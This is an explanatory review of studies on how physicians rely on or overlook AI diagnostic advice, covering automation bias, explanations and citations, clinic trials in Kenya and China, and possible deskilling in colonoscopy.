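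Gaube and colleagues also describe some physicians as consistently susceptible to wrong advice. In their study, 28% of radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was inaccurate, while another 28% gave the right diagnosis both times. This is weak evidence that there are two kinds of radiologist. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being misled in each case, 25% would be wrong both times and 25% right both times by chance. A hospital would need many more than two cases per physician to find out who relies too much on AI.

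### The same suggestion, visible and hidden

Another way to isolate the effect of advice is to generate it in every case but show it in only some. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) did this with 13 family physicians in Spain, who held 260 consultations with simulated patients based on difficult cases. A GPT-4o-based assistant listened to every consultation and produced diagnoses, but displayed them in only 140, chosen at random. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

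When the AI's main suggestion was wrong and the physician could see it, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations. When the suggestion was wrong but hidden, the physician made the same mistake in 19 of 47. Readers can calculate the figures for correct suggestions from the published counts, assuming the AI was right in all the remaining consultations.

| AI's main suggestion | Physician agreed, suggestion hidden | Physician agreed, suggestion visible | Difference |
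|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) | 16 points |
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | 18 points |

Physicians agreed with wrong advice 57% of the time, but most of that agreement would probably have occurred without their seeing the advice. Difficult cases lead people and models to the same mistakes, and the assistant built its suggestions from the physician's own questions, so a physician who pursued a wrong idea could lead the assistant to it. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all of the agreement could be mistaken for physicians following the advice.

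The remaining difference for wrong suggestions was 17 percentage points after adjustment, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). The 95% confidence interval ran from 3 points lower to 37 points higher, so the result is compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a lot of it.

Visible suggestions increased agreement by about the same amount whether they were right or wrong, so these rough counts show no sign that the physicians could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They still benefited overall because the AI was right more often than wrong. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which at least one was correct rose from 62.3% to 74.6% after adjustment. The unaided physicians had no reference works or other diagnostic aids, so the improvement over ordinary practice might be smaller.

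### Advice that physicians leave out

Physicians can also do worse by rejecting or overlooking good advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized study from April 2026 in which 101 US generalist physicians wrote management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician handled six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

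Specialists had rated the possible actions in each case by how much good or harm they could do. An automated grader compared the plans with these ratings and calculated a score called F1:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P, or precision, is the share of proposed actions that the specialists considered appropriate. R, or recall, is the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Both give more weight to actions with serious consequences. A plan with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50% scores about 62%, so a physician can lose many points without recommending anything harmful.

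Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but lower than many AI systems working alone. When they used GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. In the transcripts, from 222 cases handled by 72 physicians, the model often made appropriate recommendations that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' own plans or GPT-5.4 as they had used it, evidently because each had thought of things the other missed.

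AI systems also make omission errors. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems alone, the systems made potentially severe errors in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. Because an incomplete answer can look just like a complete one, a physician who treats the AI's list as exhaustive may make an omission error without following any wrong advice. A physician who skims the list may also leave out something the AI got right.

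It isn't clear how many of the physicians' omissions were real rejections of advice. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, and a generalist might do these without writing them down or might not consider them part of the question. In the assisted cases, the physicians gave no answer before consulting the AI, so the study can't provide a RAIR. The transcript analysis looked at appropriate recommendations that physicians left out, so it doesn't show how often they accepted bad ones.

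An earlier vignette trial found a similar loss. According to Sánchez, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians often didn't use the better answer available to them, though the 92% also depends on how well the researchers prompted the model.

In radiology, the same people can rely on AI too much and too little. In the study of breast imaging reports, early-stage residents placed only 44% of malignant cases in the right diagnostic category when the AI's estimate was right, and 16% when it was wrong. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues attribute part of this to a lack of skill, since a resident who can't turn findings into a category may not know how to use a correct risk estimate. They also warn that experience can cause under-reliance, because senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct alert that contradicts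 their first impression.

Dratsch's mammography experiment suggests that experience doesn't solve the problem. More experienced radiologists were better at resisting the AI's wrong suggestions, but hardly any better at using its correct ones. Radiologists at all three experience levels misrated roughly a fifth of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was right.

As with the intensive care doctors, the radiologists' opinions of the advice did not predict their behavior well. Radiologists in the study by Gaube and colleagues rated identical advice lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but as a group their diagnoses were no less accurate than those of radiologists who believed it came from a person. The less specialized physicians' ratings did not differ significantly between the two supposed sources.

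Physicians also reject good advice, so a general warning to be skeptical can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose a tool is right in 120 cases where a physician is initially wrong, and wrong in 30 cases where she is initially right. If a warning raises the share of those 30 cases in which she keeps her correct answer (her RSR) from 60% to 80%, it prevents 6 errors. If it also lowers the share of the 120 cases in which she accepts the tool's correct answer (her RAIR) from 60% to 50%, it adds 12.

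## What explanations, citations and order of presentation do to reliance

A general warning leads physicians to discount good and bad advice alike. An explanation should work better because physicians can check its reasons and accept or reject the advice depending on whether they are sound. Both RAIR and RSR should then rise.

An explanation could also make a physician more likely to follow a wrong alert. Suppose the sepsis banner for the woman with heart failure had listed fever, a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a raised white cell count as its reasons. A careful physician might notice that the list omits her swollen legs and distended neck veins and conclude that the model had no data on them, but a busy one might see four true findings that all fit sepsis and order the fluid with more confidence than before.

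### Showing what the model looked at

In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They worked through two cases without AI, then six with an AI's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an image explanation of each prediction.

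Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of advice raised or lowered that figure.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and that difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit remains possible, but not a full recovery.

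Heat maps, which color the parts of an image that most affected a prediction, have also added little for specialists. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and because the three conditions came one after another, it could have come from looking at the scan again.

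### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

LLM tools cite sources more often than they show heat maps. Citations seem like a stronger safeguard because a physician can read the cited passage and judge whether it supports the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using a tool that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and displays the passages its answer draws on.

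The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, saw the tool's choice and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and then kept or changed the original answer. The tool gave no reasoning of its own.

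Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their RAIR was 64.3% and their RSR 64.6%, so they accepted about two thirds of good advice and resisted about two thirds of bad advice. These are averages, and the results differed greatly depending on whether the advice seemed to have a supporting citation.

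| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When the AI was wrong and a passage seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer 15 times out of 23. Chanda and colleagues suggest that many of these passages concerned the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence to settle the question. Such a passage can do more harm than no citation, because the physician believes she has checked the AI's answer.

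It was reasonable for the physicians to pay attention to citations. In the disagreements where either they or the AI was right, the AI was right 84% of the time when a passage seemed to support it and 67% of the time when none did. If the physicians had treated all advice as they treated advice without apparent support, they would have abandoned about 4 right answers for wrong advice instead of 17, but they would have corrected only about 58 errors instead of 110 and been less accurate overall.

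The citations also may not have caused the difference. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad passages. A physician who already found the answer plausible might have rated a passage generously and switched even if the passage had no influence. The researchers told physicians to rate support separately from whether they believed the answer, but people can't always do that. The groups are small (23 and 25 decisions), but their confidence intervals (17% to 53% and 79% to 100%) are far enough apart that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

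The study had no group that saw the AI's answer without citations, and every physician got a second look at each question. The second look probably accounted for little of the improvement. The published counts imply that physicians made all 110 corrections on questions the AI got right, and none on the 44 where they and the AI were both wrong. The counts also imply that in six of the 23 answers physicians changed from right to wrong, the AI had agreed with their original choice, so wrong advice can't have caused those six changes.

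Citations might work better or worse in everyday use than they did in this study. The researchers hid the names of the sources, so physicians couldn't give extra weight to a famous guideline. They also highlighted the relevant sentences, which made checking easier than usual, and used only the questions for which the tool classified the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the pool.

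Earlier research suggests that explanations and citations can themselves increase reliance. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which heat maps made radiologists quicker to accept both right and wrong diagnoses, and another in which non-experts reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

### Explanations written to fit a diagnosis

An LLM can also write an explanation of a diagnosis. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) compared such explanations with other kinds in 153 primary care physicians, 320 medical students and 623 laypeople. Participants saw an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph in one of four forms: with only a confidence level, with a heat map, with similar photographs that had the same diagnosis, or with a short written explanation.

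The researchers gave GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images, a diagnosis from a separate image model and told it to explain why the diagnosis was right. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V wrote a case for the wrong answer, but it rarely invented features. In one example, the image model had mistaken an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. A reader who checked that detail against the photograph could easily have agreed with the explanation.

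The laypeople had to tell melanomas from ordinary moles, and the AI was right on ten of each person's 12 images. Written explanations affected accuracy the most, raising it by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 when it was wrong. The diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6.

The physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, without a history or an examination. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, however it was explained. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia University's DBMI, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but someone with less experience may take it as another reason to believe the diagnosis.

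That is plausible, but the physicians' scores are weak evidence for it. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have scored the same. The physicians also passed over a lot of good advice. The AI was right on about four images in five, yet even with its help their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time. People who often leave out the AI's answer will resist some wrong advice without recognizing that it is wrong.

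The comparison with medical students is fairer because students and physicians did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they correctly answered some of the images the AI got right but none of the images it got wrong. After statistical adjustment, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

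However, this measure mixes deference with ignorance. Each participant saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would have about a three in four chance of missing all of them, and could then be counted as deferential. More knowledgeable participants would score better even if they were no more skeptical. Expertise probably protects physicians to some extent, as it did in the mammography experiment, but this study can't show how much of that protection comes from judging explanations well.

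Adding written explanations to the AI's diagnosis did not improve physicians' accuracy, which rose by 17.7 percentage points with explanations and by 25.8 with the diagnosis alone. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation. That is true of the averages, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations may have had another benefit, since the confidence of physicians who saw them tracked accuracy better than it did without AI. A physician who knows when she is unsure is more likely to refer the patient or order a test.

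### Seeing the AI's answer first

Anchoring, the tendency of the first answer a person sees to pull their later judgment toward it, should make a physician rely more on an AI's answer if she sees it before forming her own.

Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning the order. Some participants gave a diagnosis, then saw the AI's answer and could revise. Others saw the AI's answer with the photograph from the start, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the AI's answer hidden. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, but the order made almost no difference among those who received only the AI's diagnosis.

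The evidence that clinicians defer more when the AI's suggestion comes first is less firm than Columbia DBMI's description of them as "noticeably more likely to defer." The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of order and explanation, leaving about 19 in each group, so a 19-point difference represents three or four physicians. After adjustment, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval −4.4 to 28.6). The order had no significant effect on the accuracy of the physicians' final answers.

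Answering before seeing the advice doesn't fully protect physicians either. All of the dermatology physicians in the citation study answered first, and they still gave up most of their correct answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterward. So although answering first protects more of a physician's correct answers, it may also make the advice less likely to correct her mistakes.

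### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues obtained the most encouraging result for explanations. In their 2026 experiment, 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, diagnosed 20 published cases. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

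- **Short answer:** one diagnosis with little or no explanation, averaging 63 words.
- **List:** five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification.
- **Step-by-step:** one diagnosis with the reasoning that led to it, averaging 189 words.

| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong |
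|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List (first diagnosis) | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with right and wrong explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step advice was statistically significant. It was also 7.2 points larger than the gain from the short answer (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points larger than the gain from the list.

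Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The last column supports this only when reasoning is compared with the list. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who read its reasoning agreed with it about as often as those who got the short answer. Their advantage over the short-answer group came from accepting the AI's correct answers slightly more often.

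Other evidence suggests that the radiologists were not checking the steps closely. Those given step-by-step advice agreed with a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the explanation contained errors, and 90.8% of the time when the explanation was also correct. The two figures come from different cases, so the small difference means little, but radiologists who read the reasoning closely should have been more hesitant when it was flawed.

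GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 16 of the 20 cases right, than when it gave a short answer, with 15 right. The extra correct case could account for at most 5 of the 7.2 points, if every radiologist got it wrong with the short answer and right with the reasoning. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right. In the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step advice, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and step-by-step advice had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

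The list did badly even though physicians are used to working with lists of possible diagnoses. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list look complete, so radiologists stop considering other diagnoses. The result suggests that showing physicians more alternatives won't necessarily make them think more broadly.

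### Why the results differ

Physicians' average accuracy rose by similar amounts in the citation and step-by-step studies, 11.8 points in one and 12.2 in the other. The studies' results appear to conflict only when the advice was wrong, and in those cases the step-by-step format did no better than a short answer. None of the four experiments clearly shows that an explanation helps physicians catch more errors than the same advice without one.

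| Study | Clinicians and task | Explanation | AI accuracy | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians judging causes of respiratory failure | Image explanation | Half of predictions from a biased model | No significant benefit |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology physicians answering multiple-choice questions | Cited passages | About 88% | Less resistance if a passage seemed supportive |
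| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians diagnosing skin photographs | Heat map, similar images or text | About 79% | Little change, from a very low starting accuracy |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists diagnosing scans | Short answer, list or reasoning | 65% to 80% | Reasoning similar to short answer, list worse |

Task difficulty explains part of the contrast between the two dermatology studies. The physicians who answered multiple-choice questions started at 70.8% accuracy, so they could switch from a right answer to a wrong one far more often than the primary care physicians, who started at 11.5%.

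Expertise can't be the whole explanation. It would explain the laypeople's results and perhaps the students', but supportive-looking citations seem to have misled physicians working in their own specialty.

The kind of explanation could also matter, since citations may be less useful than reasoning for catching a wrong answer. A radiologist can check a reasoning step, such as a claim about a mass in the liver, against the scan. A guideline passage describes a disease in general, so a physician can confirm that it is accurate without learning whether it applies to the patient. None of the experiments tested this, because none gave the same group of clinicians both reasoning and citations.

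The effect of the AI's error rate is also untested. Physicians may read explanations more critically if they see frequent mistakes, and may learn to skip them if the tool is nearly always right. The error rate varied between these studies, but so did other factors, so comparing the studies cannot isolate its effect. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these experiments, but their remaining mistakes may come with more convincing arguments.

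Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the question about citations. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic, and it would include answers with no citations. Researchers could add reasoning as another condition and vary whether physicians answer before seeing the AI's answer. Testing reasoning and citations together would be especially useful, because tools such as OpenEvidence often give physicians a few paragraphs of prose with sources, and none of these four experiments examined that combination.

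## What has been observed in working clinics

The physicians in those experiments were not treating real patients, so the effect of wrong advice in working clinics could be larger or smaller than the effect measured.

Real tools are wrong less often than the recommendations in the trial of AI-trained physicians, which were altered to contain errors for half of the vignettes. In a Kenyan trial described below, reviewers judged only about 4% of an LLM's most serious warnings to be unsafe or inappropriate. Suppose wrong advice misleads a physician 30% of the time. Over 1,000 cases, physicians would make 150 errors if half of the advice were wrong, and 12 if 4% were. If they became less watchful because mistakes were rarer, and wrong advice misled them twice as often, the total would still be only 24. An experiment can therefore estimate how physicians respond to a wrong answer, but not how many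 patients a tool will harm.

Physicians in a vignette study may also check advice more carefully than usual because they know researchers are watching, or less carefully because nobody can get hurt. The AI-trained physicians had over 12 minutes per vignette, while specialists in a Chinese trial described below spent about four minutes with each patient. But with a real patient, a physician can also find evidence against the advice by asking another question, repeating an examination or ordering a test.

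### Advice at the click of a button

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. In February 2024, Penda added an LLM tool called AI Consult to its record system. Clinicians could click a button to get comments from OpenAI's GPT-4o on the visit so far.

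For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the system. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), most often a recommendation for an unsuitable drug. Clinicians followed this advice fully in 25 of the 115 visits and partly in another 42, which together make up 58%. They acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

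The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians preferred bad advice to good. The researchers audited the 37 most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could follow such advice by leaving the plan alone, whereas beneficial advice counted only if the clinician changed the plan and reduced a risk. A tendency to stick with the first plan could explain much of the gap.

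The count of harmful advice is also uncertain. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 serious cases, and follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice. It was more common for clinicians to keep to a potentially harmful plan after the model had given helpful guidance, which happened in 362 visits.

### What had to change before clinicians acted

Penda rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask. The new version checks the notes each time a clinician leaves a field such as diagnosis or medications. It then shows a green checkmark, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge the pop-up but can then overrule it.

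*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the software generated the same warnings but hid them. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees are co-authors.

The hidden warnings served as a baseline for measuring the effect of the visible ones. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so clinicians with the tool were largely ignoring the pop-ups. The share later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

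Some of the necessary changes were technical. In early tests, warnings appeared when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check earlier. After the launch, Penda cut the tool's response time to under three seconds and stopped it from requesting tests that the clinics didn't offer.

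Penda also coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, and colleagues presented real cases in which a warning had helped. Managers told each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers.

That ranking could encourage automation bias, because it rewards clinicians for satisfying the model whether or not the model is right. Across both groups of clinicians, independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment warning and 34% of those that ended with a green checkmark, so the warnings did carry information. But about a third of the unresolved red warnings concerned treatment the physicians considered acceptable, and a clinician who takes a green checkmark as approval may stop looking for treatment errors, even though about a third of those visits had one.

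### Better notes and better care

The independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates in this table are calculated from the published reductions for the period after the first month.

| Type of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
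| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

An error rate of 57% is very high. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* warns that the high starting rates and a nonstandard way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The raters also saw only the visit notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

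In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, and academic physicians who read the notes preferred the assisted plans. But physicians at the clinics, who examined the same patients and didn't know which plans were assisted, saw little or no improvement.

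Patients at Penda did not clearly benefit either. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients had answered.

### The randomized trial at Penda

A later trial, which ran from April to July 2025, was designed to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

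Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment may have reversed the direction of the difference because the clinics were unevenly represented in the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more failures per 1,000 patients, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

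Reviewers again rated the assisted notes higher, but prescribing changed little. Clinicians gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever in the AI group and 79% in the control group.

The trial gave clinicians no incentive to follow the tool. An expert panel examined 1,000 red warnings and considered 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 warnings were rated lower than mostly safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of those 716 cases involved sound advice. Clinicians in these clinics therefore under-relied on serious warnings much more often than they over-relied on them.

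The trial can't rule out rare harms. Six patients died and 27 went to the hospital, and an independent review linked none of these events to the tool. But even if the tool seriously harmed none of the 4,693 patients in the AI group, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, the tool would seriously harm about 250 patients a year over Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

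Harm from over-reliance is easier to detect in cancer screening, where a missed tumor often shows up later. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, in which radiologists reading mammograms with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76. If AI had made the radiologists much less careful overall, that rate should have risen.

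### The PreA trial and the search for changed notes

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in specialists' notes. Their chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients at two hospitals in western China before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report with a history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each PreA report. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used PreA alone (3.1 minutes versus 4.4).

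The researchers reasoned that if specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions, their notes would differ from those they wrote without its report. They trained a classifier on two thirds of 876 notes and tested whether it could identify which of the rest came from patients who had used PreA. It scored an F1 of 0.57 (P = 0.81). Since 576 of the 876 notes came from those patients, flipping a coin would score about the same. The researchers also compared history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately and found no significant differences.

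Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. The test would have missed several kinds of influence:

- **Adoption in the physician's own words.** Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, an arrangement meant to prevent them from copying it into their notes. A specialist could accept its diagnosis and still write an ordinary note.
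- **Occasional changes.** If the report had changed the diagnosis for one patient in 20, only about 29 of the 576 notes would be different, and their wording might not reveal it.
- **Substitutions.** For diagnoses, tests and treatments, the researchers compared how many each note listed. Replacing one drug with another leaves the number unchanged.
- **Habits that carry over.** The same specialists saw patients with and without reports, so anything they picked up from the reports could also have affected their other notes.
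- **Decisions nobody wrote down.** Many notes had blank sections. A note also doesn't show which questions a specialist skipped because the report seemed to answer them.

The researchers could have tested the classifier's sensitivity by altering the diagnoses in a known share of notes and checking whether it detected the changes. Without such a check, the classifier's failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there was none.

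Other results suggest that the reports had some influence. Seventy-two specialists (about 65%) called PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of them chose its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features. Its diagnoses agreed substantially with the specialist's in 66.7% of cases, and most of the remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare. Researchers could find out how much of that agreement came from the report by having every patient use the chatbot but withholding the report from some specialists, as the Spanish experiment did with its hidden suggestions.

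### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Automation bias affects decisions made with a tool. A physician who relies on a tool for long enough might also get worse at working without it, and measuring this loss of skill requires a different test.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to detect polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, in 1,443 patients. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

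The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. Adjusted for factors including the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced.

The study compared results before and after AI was adopted, without a comparison group of centers that never adopted it, so it can't separate AI's effect from anything else that changed that winter, such as workload, staffing or patient mix. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that once the centers had the tool, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. This makes it less likely that endoscopists saved the AI for particular patients, but it doesn't make the earlier and later periods comparable.

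Even if AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to a machine that marks polyps. In that case, a reminder might restore their performance. Budzyń and colleagues themselves refer to an effect on "endoscopist behaviour". A follow-up after several months without AI could help distinguish a lapse in attention from a lasting loss of skill.

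The evidence since then is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal". It also says that automation bias might cause loss of skill, which is plausible, but the Polish study did not test this. Sánchez, who searched the literature until August 2026, still classifies the Polish result as a signal from a single study, open to confounding.

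At Penda, clinicians seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. The clinicians who saw the warnings may have become better at their work, or may just have learned to write notes that triggered fewer warnings. Nobody measured how they performed after losing access to the tool.

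Even if the Polish drop is real and lasting, AI could still increase the number of patients whose adenomas are found. In two randomized trials that Sánchez cites, it raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points while in use. If detection fell by 6 points whenever AI was off, an endoscopist who used it in more than roughly 30% to 40% of colonoscopies would find adenomas in more patients than if they had never used it. This estimate combines results from different hospitals, so it is rough. The loss would matter most for patients treated where the tool is unavailable or has failed.

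### What incident reports leave out

During the 2025 study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues found no case where the tool's advice had created a new risk. In three of the seven, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course, including one where a clinician prescribed a drug that should not be used in early pregnancy.

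In another three cases, the clinician did not act on warnings that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One of these patients, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died after the software produced several red warnings. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups were unreliable in the first month and the system did not yet record whether warnings were acknowledged.

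The earlier safety review found the kind of error expected from automation bias: a clinician followed AI Consult's advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. Physicians found the case by rereading a random sample of visits. In that sample, harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 of 1,469 visits, or 4.6%. At the same rate, the AI group of the 2025 study would have had more than 900 such visits, yet no safety report described one. The newer version may well have given better advice, and many of these errors would have been minor, but the gap suggests that a reporting system can miss many such cases.

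People usually file a report when they notice harm or a near miss, so an unnecessary antibiotic that causes no obvious reaction is unlikely to prompt one. A physician who doesn't realize that advice changed a dose won't mention it, and an ordinary medical record contains the final order but not the physician's first intention or what was on the screen. Omission errors leave even less evidence. Penda had more evidence because it had also stored the hidden warnings. These showed that the software had flagged a young adult with chest pain who later died, and whose clinician did not have the tool.

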